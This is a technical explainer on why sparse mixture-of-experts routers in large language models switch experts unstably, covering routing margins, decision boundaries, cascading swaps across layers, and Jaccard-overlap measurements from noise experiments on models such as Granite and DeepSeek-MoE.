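# Unstable expert selection in sparse mixture-of-experts models: causes, remedies and evidence

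## What a sparse mixture-of-experts router does, and three ways it can be unstable

A sparse mixture-of-experts model is a neural network, today usually a large language model, in which a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each piece of input. A small function, the router, scores the experts for each piece of input, and the scores determine which experts run. This design lets developers add parameters (the learned numbers in a network) much faster than they add computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, according to the report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

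The drawback is that each expert in a layer either runs or does not, so a very small change in the scores can change whether it runs. Researchers call this unstable routing, but they use the phrase for several different things.

### From tokens to experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector one after another. The vector's value at any point in this process is the token's hidden state. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each hidden state contains 7,168 numbers.

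Each layer of a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has two parts. Attention carries information between tokens, so that the hidden state of "bank" depends on whether "river" or "savings" comes before it. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original width. A residual connection adds the network's output to its input.

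In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many feed-forward networks, called experts, which have the same shape but different weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer and sends each token to six of them. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to choose six experts from 384, and the model makes a new selection for each token at every layer. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) points out that routing often follows a token's form (its syntax, position or language), so the word "expert" does not imply a specialist in a subject such as chemistry or law.

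### One token through the layer

Let $x$ be the hidden state of one token and $N$ the number of experts. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix with one row $w_i$ for each expert, and some routers add a constant $b_i$:

$$s_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Here $s_i$ is the router score of expert $i$. The router computes these scores with a single linear map, which *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard router in modern open models. The router is much smaller than the experts it selects. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its matrix has about 2.75 million entries, compared with about 66 million in each expert.

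Top-k routing keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

$$S = \mathrm{TopK}(s, k)$$

Each selected expert $E_i$ then processes $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a gate weight $g_i$. In the common softmax version,

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

and the residual connection adds $h$ to the hidden state.

Suppose four experts A, B, C and D have router scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and $k = 2$. A and B run, with gate weights 0.73 and 0.27, and the program doesn't compute the outputs of C and D. If B's score falls to 0.89, C replaces it with a weight of 0.25. A change of 0.11 in one score has then replaced a quarter of the mixture with the output of a different network. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that their top-k layer had "theoretically scary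 discontinuities", but that they had not yet seen these cause a problem in practice.

The same cut-off limits what the router can learn. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss (the model's prediction error, $L$) changes with that weight. Yoon and colleagues derive the gradient for a router score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_h L \cdot \big(E_j(x) - h\big) & j \in S \\ 0 & j \notin S \end{cases}$$

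Training therefore raises the score of a selected expert whose output would reduce the loss more than the current mixture does. The prediction loss provides no signal for an unselected expert, because the model does not compute that expert's output.

A router can be stable and still consistently choose poor experts. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B and, at its last layer, tried 32 other sets of eight experts for each token. On the 6.9% of tokens where the alternatives on average gave the correct next token a probability of at most one half, the router's own set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time. The best set raised the probability of the correct token from 40.2% to 60.6%. This gain of about 20 points is a kind of upper limit, because the experimenters used the correct answer to pick the best set, which a router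 cannot do.

### What the scoring function changes

Softmax turns each expert's score $s_i$ into $e^{s_i}$ and divides it by the sum of these exponentials over all experts. The exponential function is increasing and the divisor is the same for every expert, so softmax preserves the order of the scores. The linear scores therefore determine which experts are selected. Softmax sets the weight given to each selected expert and the size of the gradient on each score.

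For the same reason, applying softmax to all $N$ scores, keeping the top $k$ values and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same weights as selecting the top $k$ scores first and applying softmax only to those. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2025) proves this. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the rescaling is optional. With $k = 1$ it would be harmful, because the one gate weight would always equal 1 and the router would get no gradient from the prediction loss. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) routes each token to a single expert, so it uses that expert's softmax value, computed over all the experts, as the gate weight.

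Newer models often score experts with other functions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1 before the layer rescales the selected values. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the sigmoid with the square root of softplus, where softplus is $\ln(1+e^{s})$. Both functions rise with $s$, so they too keep the order. They differ a good deal in the weights they produce, here for two selected experts after rescaling:

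| Scoring function | Value before rescaling | Gate weights for scores 2 and 1 | Gate weights for scores 8 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $e^{s}$ divided by the common sum | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-s})$ | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Square root of softplus | $\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{s})}$ | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.54 and 0.46 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so an expert that scores two points above another gets more than seven times its weight, however high both scores are. The sigmoid flattens at high scores. At a score of 8 its slope is about 0.0003, so the gradient hardly changes the score. The square root of softplus has no upper limit and continues to separate high scores. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports a better baseline with sigmoid than with softmax, but its main experiments use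 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The shape of the function affects which experts the router picks only when a selection bias is added to the function's output. DeepSeek-V3 adds such a bias to each expert's sigmoid value when it picks the top $k$, to spread tokens over the experts, and leaves the bias out of the gate weights. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Router scores of 8 and 6 are only 0.002 apart after the sigmoid, so a bias of 0.003 in favour of the lower one reverses their order. Scores of 2 and 0 are 0.38 apart after the sigmoid, so the same bias leaves their order unchanged.

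### Capacity, dropped tokens and shared experts

Models process tokens in batches, and the experts usually sit on different chips. Early systems needed to know in advance how many tokens each expert would receive, so they fixed an expert capacity. Fedus and colleagues define it as

$$\text{expert capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens per batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

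With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 160 tokens. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, 40 of them are dropped, meaning that the expert does not process them and the residual connection passes their hidden states to the next layer unchanged. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped. Even so, a capacity limit makes the treatment of each token depend on the other tokens in its batch, and Li warns that the limit can easily make training and later use inconsistent. Later software, such as MegaBlocks, lets each expert process all the tokens it receives. DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or in use.

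Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token and bypass the router. With $E^{\text{sh}}_m$ for the shared experts, the full layer is

$$y = x + \sum_{m} E^{\text{sh}}_m(x) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts do not each learn a copy of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one per layer and Kimi K3 has two, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has none. Shared experts are not part of the selection, so their contribution cannot jump when the selection changes.

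### From 1991 to 896 experts

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained a set of simple networks to divide up the task of telling vowels apart. In early mixtures, all the experts usually ran and a gating function blended their outputs, so computation grew in proportion to the number of experts. Shazeer and colleagues made the mixture sparse in 2017 with top-k selection, and built models of up to 137 billion parameters around layers with up to thousands of experts. In 2021 the Switch Transformer cut the selection to one expert per token and reached a trillion parameters. Mixtral 8×7B, a widely used open model, chose two experts from eight, which allows only 28 combinations. Expert pools have grown quickly since then. Kimi K2, with 1 trillion parameters, appeared in July 2025 and takes eight experts from 384. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April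 2026 and has since replaced it with an official version, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page. *Kimi K3*, published in July 2026, describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that activates 16 of 896 routed experts per token.

### Sensitivity, fluctuation and mismatch

The router's selection of experts depends on the input, the model's weights and the arithmetic that combines them. A change in any of these can alter the selection.

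Routing sensitivity means that a slight change in the input changes which experts the router selects, even though the weights stay fixed. Suppose a user types "wheres the parcel I ordered on Tuesday" and then retypes it with the apostrophe. The word "Tuesday" is the same both times, but its hidden state differs slightly because attention draws on the earlier words. In some layers, that difference may be enough for the router to select a different expert for "Tuesday".

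Routing fluctuation occurs when the router selects different experts for the same input as the weights change during training. For example, an engineer might run the same recipe through copies of a model saved on Monday and Tuesday, and find that "butter" has moved from expert 12 to expert 40. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *StableMoE*, studied the problem in models with one active expert per token. They considered it wasteful because the same input trains several experts in turn, but the final model uses only one of them for that input. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, up to 33% of tokens still switched experts in the final epoch, the last pass over the training data, when the weights should hardly change.

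Fluctuation and sensitivity to small input changes are worth distinguishing, although Nguyen and colleagues treat them as one problem, because sensitivity remains in the finished model after fluctuation has ended with training. A router does not become less sensitive just because it has stopped fluctuating, since its weights can settle while many tokens are still close to switching experts.

Routing mismatch occurs when two programs select different experts for the same input and weights because their rounding differs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The mismatch becomes serious in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training strengthens the better ones, because developers commonly use one program to generate and another to train. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning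 by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the primary source of instability in such training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes it from policy staleness, which arises because the weights have changed since the model generated the answer. Staleness affects the router as a form of fluctuation.

In plain top-k routing, all three kinds of instability occur when an expert just inside the selection swaps places with one just outside it, so the gap between their scores (the routing margin) matters for each. But a remedy for one kind does not necessarily fix the others. For example, two programs with identical rounding would select the same experts for every token, but the missing apostrophe would still change the selection in both.

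### Load imbalance and loss spikes

Load imbalance means that some experts receive far more tokens than others. Shazeer and colleagues found that it reinforces itself, because experts that the router selects more often early on get more training, improve faster, and so receive still more tokens. In the extreme case, called expert collapse, a few experts receive nearly all the tokens. Imbalance does not require unstable selection. A router that always sent every token to the same six experts would have the worst possible balance but no sensitivity, fluctuation or mismatch. A router could also spread tokens evenly while repeatedly changing which experts it selects for each token.

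"Training instability" most often refers to the loss, which may jump temporarily (a spike) or rise and never recover (divergence). Fedus and colleagues use the term this way to describe a 32-expert model that diverged when trained entirely in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. When they used the more precise float32 format only inside the router, the model trained about as well as one that used float32 throughout. *Kimi K2* (2025) likewise reports pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens with "zero loss spike", but the absence of spikes does not show how often tokens changed experts during training.

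The phenomena can still be connected. *DeepSeek-V4* reports repeated loss spikes during the model's training and ties them to outliers (abnormally large values) in the mixture-of-experts layers. Routing appeared to make the outliers worse. Computing the expert selections with slightly older weights helped prevent the spikes, which suggests that the link between routing and the loss is causal, though the report leaves the mechanism open.

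## Why nearly identical inputs can be sent to different experts

A router's scores change gradually with the token's hidden state, but the selection changes abruptly when an unselected expert's score overtakes a selected expert's. A small change in the input therefore alters the selection only if those two scores were already close.

### Flat boundaries between selections

Two experts $i$ and $j$ have equal scores at every hidden state $x$ that satisfies

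$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot x = b_j - b_i$$

This is a single linear equation. Its solutions would form a straight line if a hidden state had two numbers, and a plane if it had three. With thousands of numbers, they form the equivalent flat surface, called a hyperplane, which divides the space in two. Expert $i$ scores higher on one side and expert $j$ on the other.

The router selects a set $S$ of $k$ experts out of $N$ when every expert in $S$ scores higher than every expert outside it. Each of these $k(N-k)$ comparisons restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane, so the inputs that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides. With four experts and $k = 2$, there are six possible selections and therefore at most six regions, each with at most four sides. If two hidden states lie in the same region, so does every point on the straight line between them, because a linear score difference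 that is positive at two points is positive everywhere between them.

In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this picture to locate the jumps in a layer's output. Inside a region, the same experts run and the output varies smoothly. Jumps occur only at the boundaries, where a selected expert ties with an unselected one. A tie between two selected experts causes no jump, since both run regardless of which scores higher.

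The boundaries are flat only if the router ranks experts by their linear scores, or by the same increasing function of each score. DeepSeek-V3 adds a selection bias after a sigmoid, which makes the boundaries curved, but crossing one still swaps one expert for another.

### How far the scores can move

Sort the scores from highest to lowest as $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(N)}$. The routing margin is

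$$\gamma = s_{(k)} - s_{(k+1)}$$

Suppose a change in the input moves each score from $s_i$ to $s_i'$. The selection cannot change if every score moves by less than half the margin:

$$|s_i' - s_i| < \frac{\gamma}{2} \quad \text{for all } i$$

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, give a short proof. Take any selected expert $i$ and any unselected expert $j$. Before the change, $s_i - s_j \ge \gamma$. The change lowers $s_i$ by less than $\gamma/2$ and raises $s_j$ by less than $\gamma/2$, so

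$$s_i' - s_j' > \gamma - \frac{\gamma}{2} - \frac{\gamma}{2} = 0$$

Expert $i$ still scores higher than expert $j$. This holds for every such pair, so the selected set is the same.

If C's score in the earlier example of four experts with $k = 2$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, A, B, C and D score 2.00, 1.00, 0.99 and −1.00, and the margin between B and C is 0.01. Shifts of up to 0.004 in each score cannot change which experts are selected. But if B falls by 0.006 and C rises by 0.006, their scores become 0.994 and 0.996, and C replaces B. C's gate weight is 0.268, almost the same as B's earlier weight of 0.269.

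No such guarantee can allow score changes larger than half the margin, because B and C tie if B's score falls by exactly $\gamma/2$ and C's rises by the same amount. Larger changes are often harmless, though. For example, if every score rises by 5, the order stays the same.

The proof works for any numbers that a router ranks, provided that the margin and the shifts are measured on the same scale. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026) state the condition for softmax probabilities in *ReMoE*, which presents a method for making consecutive tokens reuse experts. In the example, the margin of 0.01 between the scores of B and C is a margin of only 0.002 between their probabilities, so a threshold chosen for one scale is wrong for the other.

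### How far the input can move

A margin measures closeness in scores. To convert it into a distance between hidden states, note that $s_i - s_j$ changes fastest when the input moves in the direction $w_i - w_j$. One unit of movement in that direction changes the difference by $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$, the length of that vector. The distance from $x$ to the surface where $i$ and $j$ tie is therefore

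$$d_{ij}(x) = \frac{s_i - s_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

and the distance to the nearest boundary of the region is the smallest $d_{ij}$ over all pairs of a selected expert $i$ and an unselected expert $j$. If the router's rows for B and C differ by a vector of length 2, the input in the example is 0.005 away from a swap. A hidden state of 7,168 numbers with a typical size of 1 has a length of about 85, so a change of less than a hundredth of one percent could be enough.

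The pair of experts with the smallest score gap may not be the pair closest to a tie. If two experts' rows differ by a length of only 0.02, a gap of 0.01 puts the hidden state 0.5 away from a tie. If the rows differ by a length of 2, a gap of 0.3 puts it only 0.15 away. The margin is therefore the right measure for judging an error in the scores, and $d_{ij}$ for judging a change in the hidden state.

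### How large the jump in the output is

Let experts $i$ and $j$ tie at a score $\tau$, and let $R$ be the $k-1$ experts that stay selected on both sides of the boundary. On one side the layer computes

$$h = \sum_{r \in R} g_r E_r(x) + g\,E_i(x), \qquad g = \frac{e^{\tau}}{e^{\tau} + \sum_{r \in R} e^{s_r}}$$

On the other side $E_j$ takes the place of $E_i$. The gate weights are the same on both sides, because the two experts have the same score at the tie. Subtracting one output from the other gives the jump:

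$$\Delta h = g\,\big(E_j(x) - E_i(x)\big)$$

The size of the jump depends on the gate weight at the boundary and on how much the two experts' outputs differ for this input. Suppose that B's output has the value 3.0 in one position. If C's value there is 2.9, the swap changes the layer's output in that position by about 0.03. If C's value is −1.0, the change is about 1.1. The margin between the experts' scores doesn't measure this difference. Two experts with close scores can produce very different outputs, or outputs so similar that the swap is harmless.

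If experts were nearly identical, switching between them would be harmless. But *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that experts that duplicate each other waste parameters. A model that makes good use of its experts will therefore usually have some jump in its output where the selected expert changes.

The gate weight limits how much the layer's output jumps when one expert replaces another. The expert at the boundary has the lowest score of the $k$ selected, so with rescaled softmax weights its share is at most $1/k$. This limit is 6.25% for 16 active experts and 100% for $k = 1$, where one expert's entire output replaces another's. The Switch Transformer does not rescale its gate weight, so its weight at a boundary is at most 0.5, because two tied experts cannot both have more than half of the softmax probability.

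The limit of $1/k$ no longer holds when the router adds a selection bias. The gate weights depend on the scores without the bias, and experts that tie with the bias usually have different scores without it. When one expert replaces the other, the rescaled weights of all the selected experts therefore jump.

Tran Huu and colleagues observed such jumps in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, with 32 experts per layer and $k = 4$. They generated thousands of random input vectors, looked for a boundary with a large jump in one output value, and moved the input across it in a straight line. The difference in output did not shrink towards zero as they shortened the step across the boundary. The experiment confirms that jumps occur in a trained network, but it does not show how large they typically are, because they searched for large jumps and used random vectors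 instead of images.

### How much of the space lies near a boundary

Exact ties are so rare that the boundaries have no volume, but this alone does not show that few inputs are at risk. The inputs at risk are those near a boundary, and a set without volume can still be close to every point. For example, the fractions on a number line have a total length of zero, yet every point on the line is arbitrarily close to a fraction.

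Tran Huu and colleagues classify the boundary points by how many experts tie at the cut-off between selected and unselected. A tie among $n+1$ experts is a discontinuity of order $n$, so a tie between two experts has order 1. Each additional tied expert adds one equation, so in a space of $D$ dimensions the order-$n$ points form flat pieces of dimension $D - n$. In three dimensions, the order-1 points form walls, the order-2 points form the edges where walls meet, and the order-3 points are corners.

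They then thicken each piece into a band that contains every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and measure how much of a ball of radius $R$ the bands fill. The share for order $n$ is at most roughly

$$C_n \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{R}\right)^n$$

where $C_n$ depends on the number of dimensions and the number of possible ties. Being near a wall requires one distance to be small, while being near an edge requires two independent distances to be small at once. The volume near order-$n$ points, divided by the volume near order-1 points, therefore shrinks like $(\varepsilon/R)^{n-1}$. For thin enough bands, nearly all the inputs near a boundary are close to a tie of just two experts. This supports remedies that need to deal with only one extra expert at a time, including the authors' own method of blending in the runner-up near a tie.

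However, the bands may have to be very thin before two-expert ties dominate. In 7,168 dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre, and a band that extends only $0.001R$ to each side of the plane contains nearly 7% of the volume. With 384 experts, there are also about 9.4 million triples that could tie, compared with 73,536 pairs.

The paper's practical test counts an input as near a boundary if some unselected expert scores within $\varepsilon$ of the $k$-th highest score. This threshold is too small by a factor of two. The paper defines the band as the inputs that can reach a tie if no score moves by more than $\varepsilon$. By the half-margin rule, the band includes inputs with margins up to $2\varepsilon$, since one score can fall while the other rises. In the example above, the scores of B and C are 0.01 apart, and moving each by 0.005 produces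 a tie. The test therefore misses inputs with margins between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, but this doesn't change how the band's volume shrinks with $\varepsilon$.

A greater limitation is that volume counts every point in the ball equally, whereas real hidden states occupy only parts of it. Suppose one boundary runs through the middle of the hidden states that a model produces for the word "the", and another runs through a region where no text produces hidden states. The bands around these boundaries could have equal volume, but only the first band would affect any tokens.

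Other theoretical work focuses on how the inputs are distributed. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies how fast a soft mixture approaches a hard choice of the single best expert. It assumes that the share of inputs with a margin below $t$ shrinks at least as fast as some power of $t$, and finds that this share determines the speed. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) relies on a comparable condition for small changes in the router's weights. Without it, a tiny change in the weights could alter the selection for a substantial share of inputs, so the condition also matters for routing fluctuation during training. Both conditions are assumptions about the data, and only measurements on real tokens can show whether a particular model meets them.

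### Why a random walk reaches a boundary

Tran Huu and colleagues also model an input that random noise keeps pushing around. The input follows Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, starting inside a region. They prove that, with probability 1, the walk leaves the region in finite time and does so at a point where exactly two experts tie.

The proof uses the differences between expert scores. Along the walk, $s_i - s_j$ is a random walk on a line, so it eventually reaches every value, including zero, where experts $i$ and $j$ tie. For three experts to tie, two independent differences must be zero at the same time. This is equivalent to a random walk in a plane hitting one particular point, which has probability zero.

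For noise of equal strength in all directions, the chance that the walk has reached a boundary by time $t$ satisfies

$$P(\text{boundary reached by time } t) \ge 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest boundary, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sqrt{t}$ is the typical distance the walk has drifted in any one direction. The probability is at least 32% when the typical drift equals $d$, 62% when it equals $2d$, and 92% when it equals $10d$. These are lower limits because the formula includes only the nearest boundary.

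This is consistent with the half-margin condition, because a walk with unlimited time can end up arbitrarily far from its starting point, and the input has then changed by more than a small amount. As long as every score stays within half the margin of its starting value, no expert is swapped, however many random steps the input has taken.

The noise in the theorem also doesn't closely resemble the changes that occur in practice. In 7,168 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves the input only about 0.012 towards or away from a given boundary, while an attacker who knows the router can direct the whole step towards it. A spelling mistake changes the hidden state in whatever direction the earlier layers produce, so it is neither random noise nor an attack. The authors acknowledge that adversarial or structured changes may behave differently from their random walk.

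### Why similar scores do not guarantee the same experts

Wang and colleagues begin with the same linear router and reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that tokens with similar hidden states must activate similar experts. Let $W$ be the router's matrix and $\lVert W \rVert$ the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For two hidden states $x$ and $x'$, the constants $b_i$ cancel, and the distance between their score vectors satisfies

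$$\lVert s(x) - s(x') \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

They sharpen this bound by using the fact that hidden states lie mostly along a limited number of directions. Let $\Pi$ keep only the part of a vector that lies along the $r$ directions that account for most of the data. Splitting $x - x'$ into that part and the remainder gives

$$\lVert W(x - x') \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x - x') \rVert + \lVert W(I - \Pi)(x - x') \rVert$$

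where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. When the remainder is negligible, two hidden states that are close along the main directions must have similar scores.

A comparison of all pairs of tokens in 16 passages of web text, at the middle layer of five models, found that similar hidden states always had similar scores. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,200 directions left almost no remainder, and the actual score differences were far below both bounds. This suggests that in trained models, the scores of similar hidden states differ by less than the bounds allow.

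The argument goes too far only in its last step, from similar scores to similar experts. In the example with A, B, C and D, the score vectors before and after the swap are 0.0085 apart, about 0.3% of their length. Yet the selections {A, B} and {A, C} share one expert out of the three that appear in either, a Jaccard overlap of one third. Combining the bound with the margin repairs the step. A selection is certain to stay the same if

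$$\lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert < \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The limit is $\gamma/\sqrt{2}$ instead of $\gamma/2$ because this distance combines the shifts of all the scores, so two scores cannot both shift by the full limit. The change in the input that the condition permits approaches zero as the margin does.

With a larger $k$, similar inputs often still get similar sets of experts. If $k = 8$ and one expert changes, the two sets share seven experts, for a Jaccard overlap of 7/9, or about 0.78. Many pairs of nearly identical inputs can therefore differ in the last expert selected but share most of the others.

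An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the lower places in the expert ranking change easily. They took the tenth-layer hidden states of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text, kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048, and compared the expert rankings before and after. The top expert usually stayed the same, but more than 40% of tokens had a different expert in sixth place. This figure overstates how often the set of selected experts changed, because it includes tokens whose fifth and sixth experts only swapped places.

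Much of the difference between ranks is probably due to scores being closer together in the middle of the ranking than at the top. If 64 scores were drawn independently from a normal distribution, the first and second would be about 0.4 standard deviations apart on average, but the sixth and seventh only about 0.09. The cut-off in top-k routing usually falls where scores are crowded like this.

Conversely, very different hidden states can have the same scores. Labzin and colleagues show that at most $N - 1$ independent directions in the hidden state can change the differences between $N$ scores. With 384 experts and 7,168 numbers per hidden state, at least 6,785 independent directions have no effect on the ranking of the linear scores.

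### Similar words can have dissimilar hidden states

All these results concern hidden states that are close as vectors, but inputs that seem similar to a reader may have hidden states that are far apart. "Car" and "automobile" enter the model as different tokens, each with its own learned vector, and in the early layers the hidden state still depends mainly on the token. The router may send the two words to different experts in those layers even when neither hidden state is near a routing boundary.

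In later layers, attention has mixed more of the context into each token's hidden state, so the same word can have dissimilar hidden states in different texts. Wang and colleagues placed "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about programming, and recorded which experts it activated in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. The selections overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. Earlier work on the OpenMoE model had found that experts specialise regardless of context, but Wang and colleagues attribute that finding to insufficient training.

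A change of experts counts as routing sensitivity only if the change in the hidden state is small. A router may be right to send "apple" to different experts when the word means a fruit in one text and a company in the other. A comparison of the experts chosen for two similar sentences should therefore include the distance between their hidden states. Otherwise, a reasonable response to context is easily mistaken for an unstable router.

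### How one swap affects later layers

A swap also changes what later routers receive. The residual connection adds the jump $\Delta h$ to the token's hidden state, and the next layer's attention and router depend on the result. Attention also passes the change on to later tokens. Zhu and colleagues note that hidden states can change with the routing even if the text stays fixed.

As a result, even a small initial change can substantially shift the scores in later layers. Before the swap, halving the change in the input halves its effect on the scores. At a boundary, the output jumps by the same amount however small the change that caused the swap. In the example where C's value was −1.0, score shifts of 0.006 changed one output value by about 1.1. If a later router multiplies that value by 0.1, one of its scores moves by 0.11, about 18 times the original shift. (This ignores normalisation,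 which rescales hidden states before they reach the router.) A token may then change experts in the later layer too, even if it had a wide margin there. The process is the same if rounding caused the first swap.

One swap can lead to others, but it does not always do so. The residual connection also carries the rest of the hidden state forward unchanged, so a small jump may have little effect on the next scores. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) gives a condition that rules out a chain of swaps, in a theory of reasoning over several steps. Each step has a "margin tube", a range of deviations from the normal computation path that are too small to change the selection. If the accumulated deviation stays inside the tube at every step, all the selections stay the same. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the selections may also stay the same when the deviation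 leaves a tube.

Experiments by Labzin and colleagues give indirect evidence of how errors build up. They replaced the information that several consecutive routers read with predictions based on earlier layers. In Phi-tiny, a 32-layer model, doing this to the last eight routers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 29%, and doing it to the last ten raised it by about 35%. In another model, Granite, doing it to five routers in the middle raised perplexity by less than 1%. Because the predictions disturbed many selections at once, these figures do not measure the effect of a single swap, but they suggest that some models tolerate altered routing far better than others.

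## Measuring how stable a router is

Stability tests compare the experts a router selects before and after a change to the hidden state, the weights or the wording of the text, or between one token and the next. A router can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a stability figure means little without a description of the test.

### Overlap between two selections

Most tests score two selections $S$ and $S'$ by their Jaccard overlap:

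$$J(S, S') = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

If $m$ of the $k$ selected experts change, the selections share $k-m$ experts and $k+m$ appear in at least one of them, so $J = (k-m)/(k+m)$. One swap among eight experts gives the 7/9 from the earlier example, and the same swap costs more when fewer experts are active:

| Experts replaced | $k = 2$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 6$ | $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
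| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | – | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Very different routing changes can produce the same average overlap. With eight active experts, a mean overlap of 0.90 could mean that the router replaced one expert for 45% of tokens, or all eight for 10% of tokens. Plotting the overlap for each token distinguishes the two cases.

A router that picks experts at random gives a baseline for overlap scores. Two random selections of $k$ experts from $N$ share $k^2/N$ experts on average. For eight experts out of 40, that is 1.6 experts, or a Jaccard overlap of about 0.12. A router that always picks the same experts is also bad, but it scores a perfect 1, so overlap should be reported together with the share of tokens that each expert receives.

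### Adding noise to the hidden state

The most common test of routing sensitivity adds random noise to the hidden state. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, applied it to Granite, an IBM model with 3.3 billion parameters, 32 layers and eight active experts out of 40. They first fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Their procedure has four steps:

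1. Run the text through the model and record the experts selected for each token in one layer.
2. Add noise to the hidden states just before that layer's attention.
3. Run the layer again and record the new selections.
4. Compute the Jaccard overlap for each token, then repeat for the other layers.

The noise is Gaussian, and its size depends on $\bar L$, the average length of the tokens' vectors:

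$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma = c\,\bar L$$

Disturbing one layer at a time keeps swaps in earlier layers from adding to the result. The noise passes through the layer's attention before it reaches the router, so the test measures the combined effect of both. Running the procedure once with $c = 0$ is a useful check, because any overlap below 1 then comes from rounding, which is a separate problem.

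Li and Wicker also tested versions of Qwen1.5-MoE (four active experts out of 60) and DeepSeek-MoE (six out of 64). With the ordinary routers, the mean overlaps were:

| Noise level $c$ | Granite, $k = 8$ | DeepSeek-MoE, $k = 6$ | Qwen1.5-MoE, $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| 0.002 | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| 0.005 | 0.650 | 0.712 | 0.614 |
| 0.010 | 0.422 | 0.624 | 0.532 |

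At level 0.005, Granite's overlap corresponds to about 1.7 replaced experts out of eight, and Qwen's to about one out of four. Qwen has the lower overlap despite fewer replacements because each one changes a larger share of its selected experts.

Noise at a level of 0.005, which Li and Wicker call "minute", moves Granite's hidden state by about 20% of its average length. The level $c$ sets the noise in each of the $D$ numbers of the hidden state, and together these form a vector of length about $\sqrt{D}\,c\,\bar L$, where $\bar L$ is the hidden state's average length. Granite has $D = 1{,}536$, so a level of 0.01 moves the hidden state by about 39% of that length and a level of 0.001 by about 4%. At 0.001, the routers kept most of their experts. The results show that ordinary routers change many selections under substantial random noise, but they are weaker evidence that a barely noticeable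 change would have the same effect.

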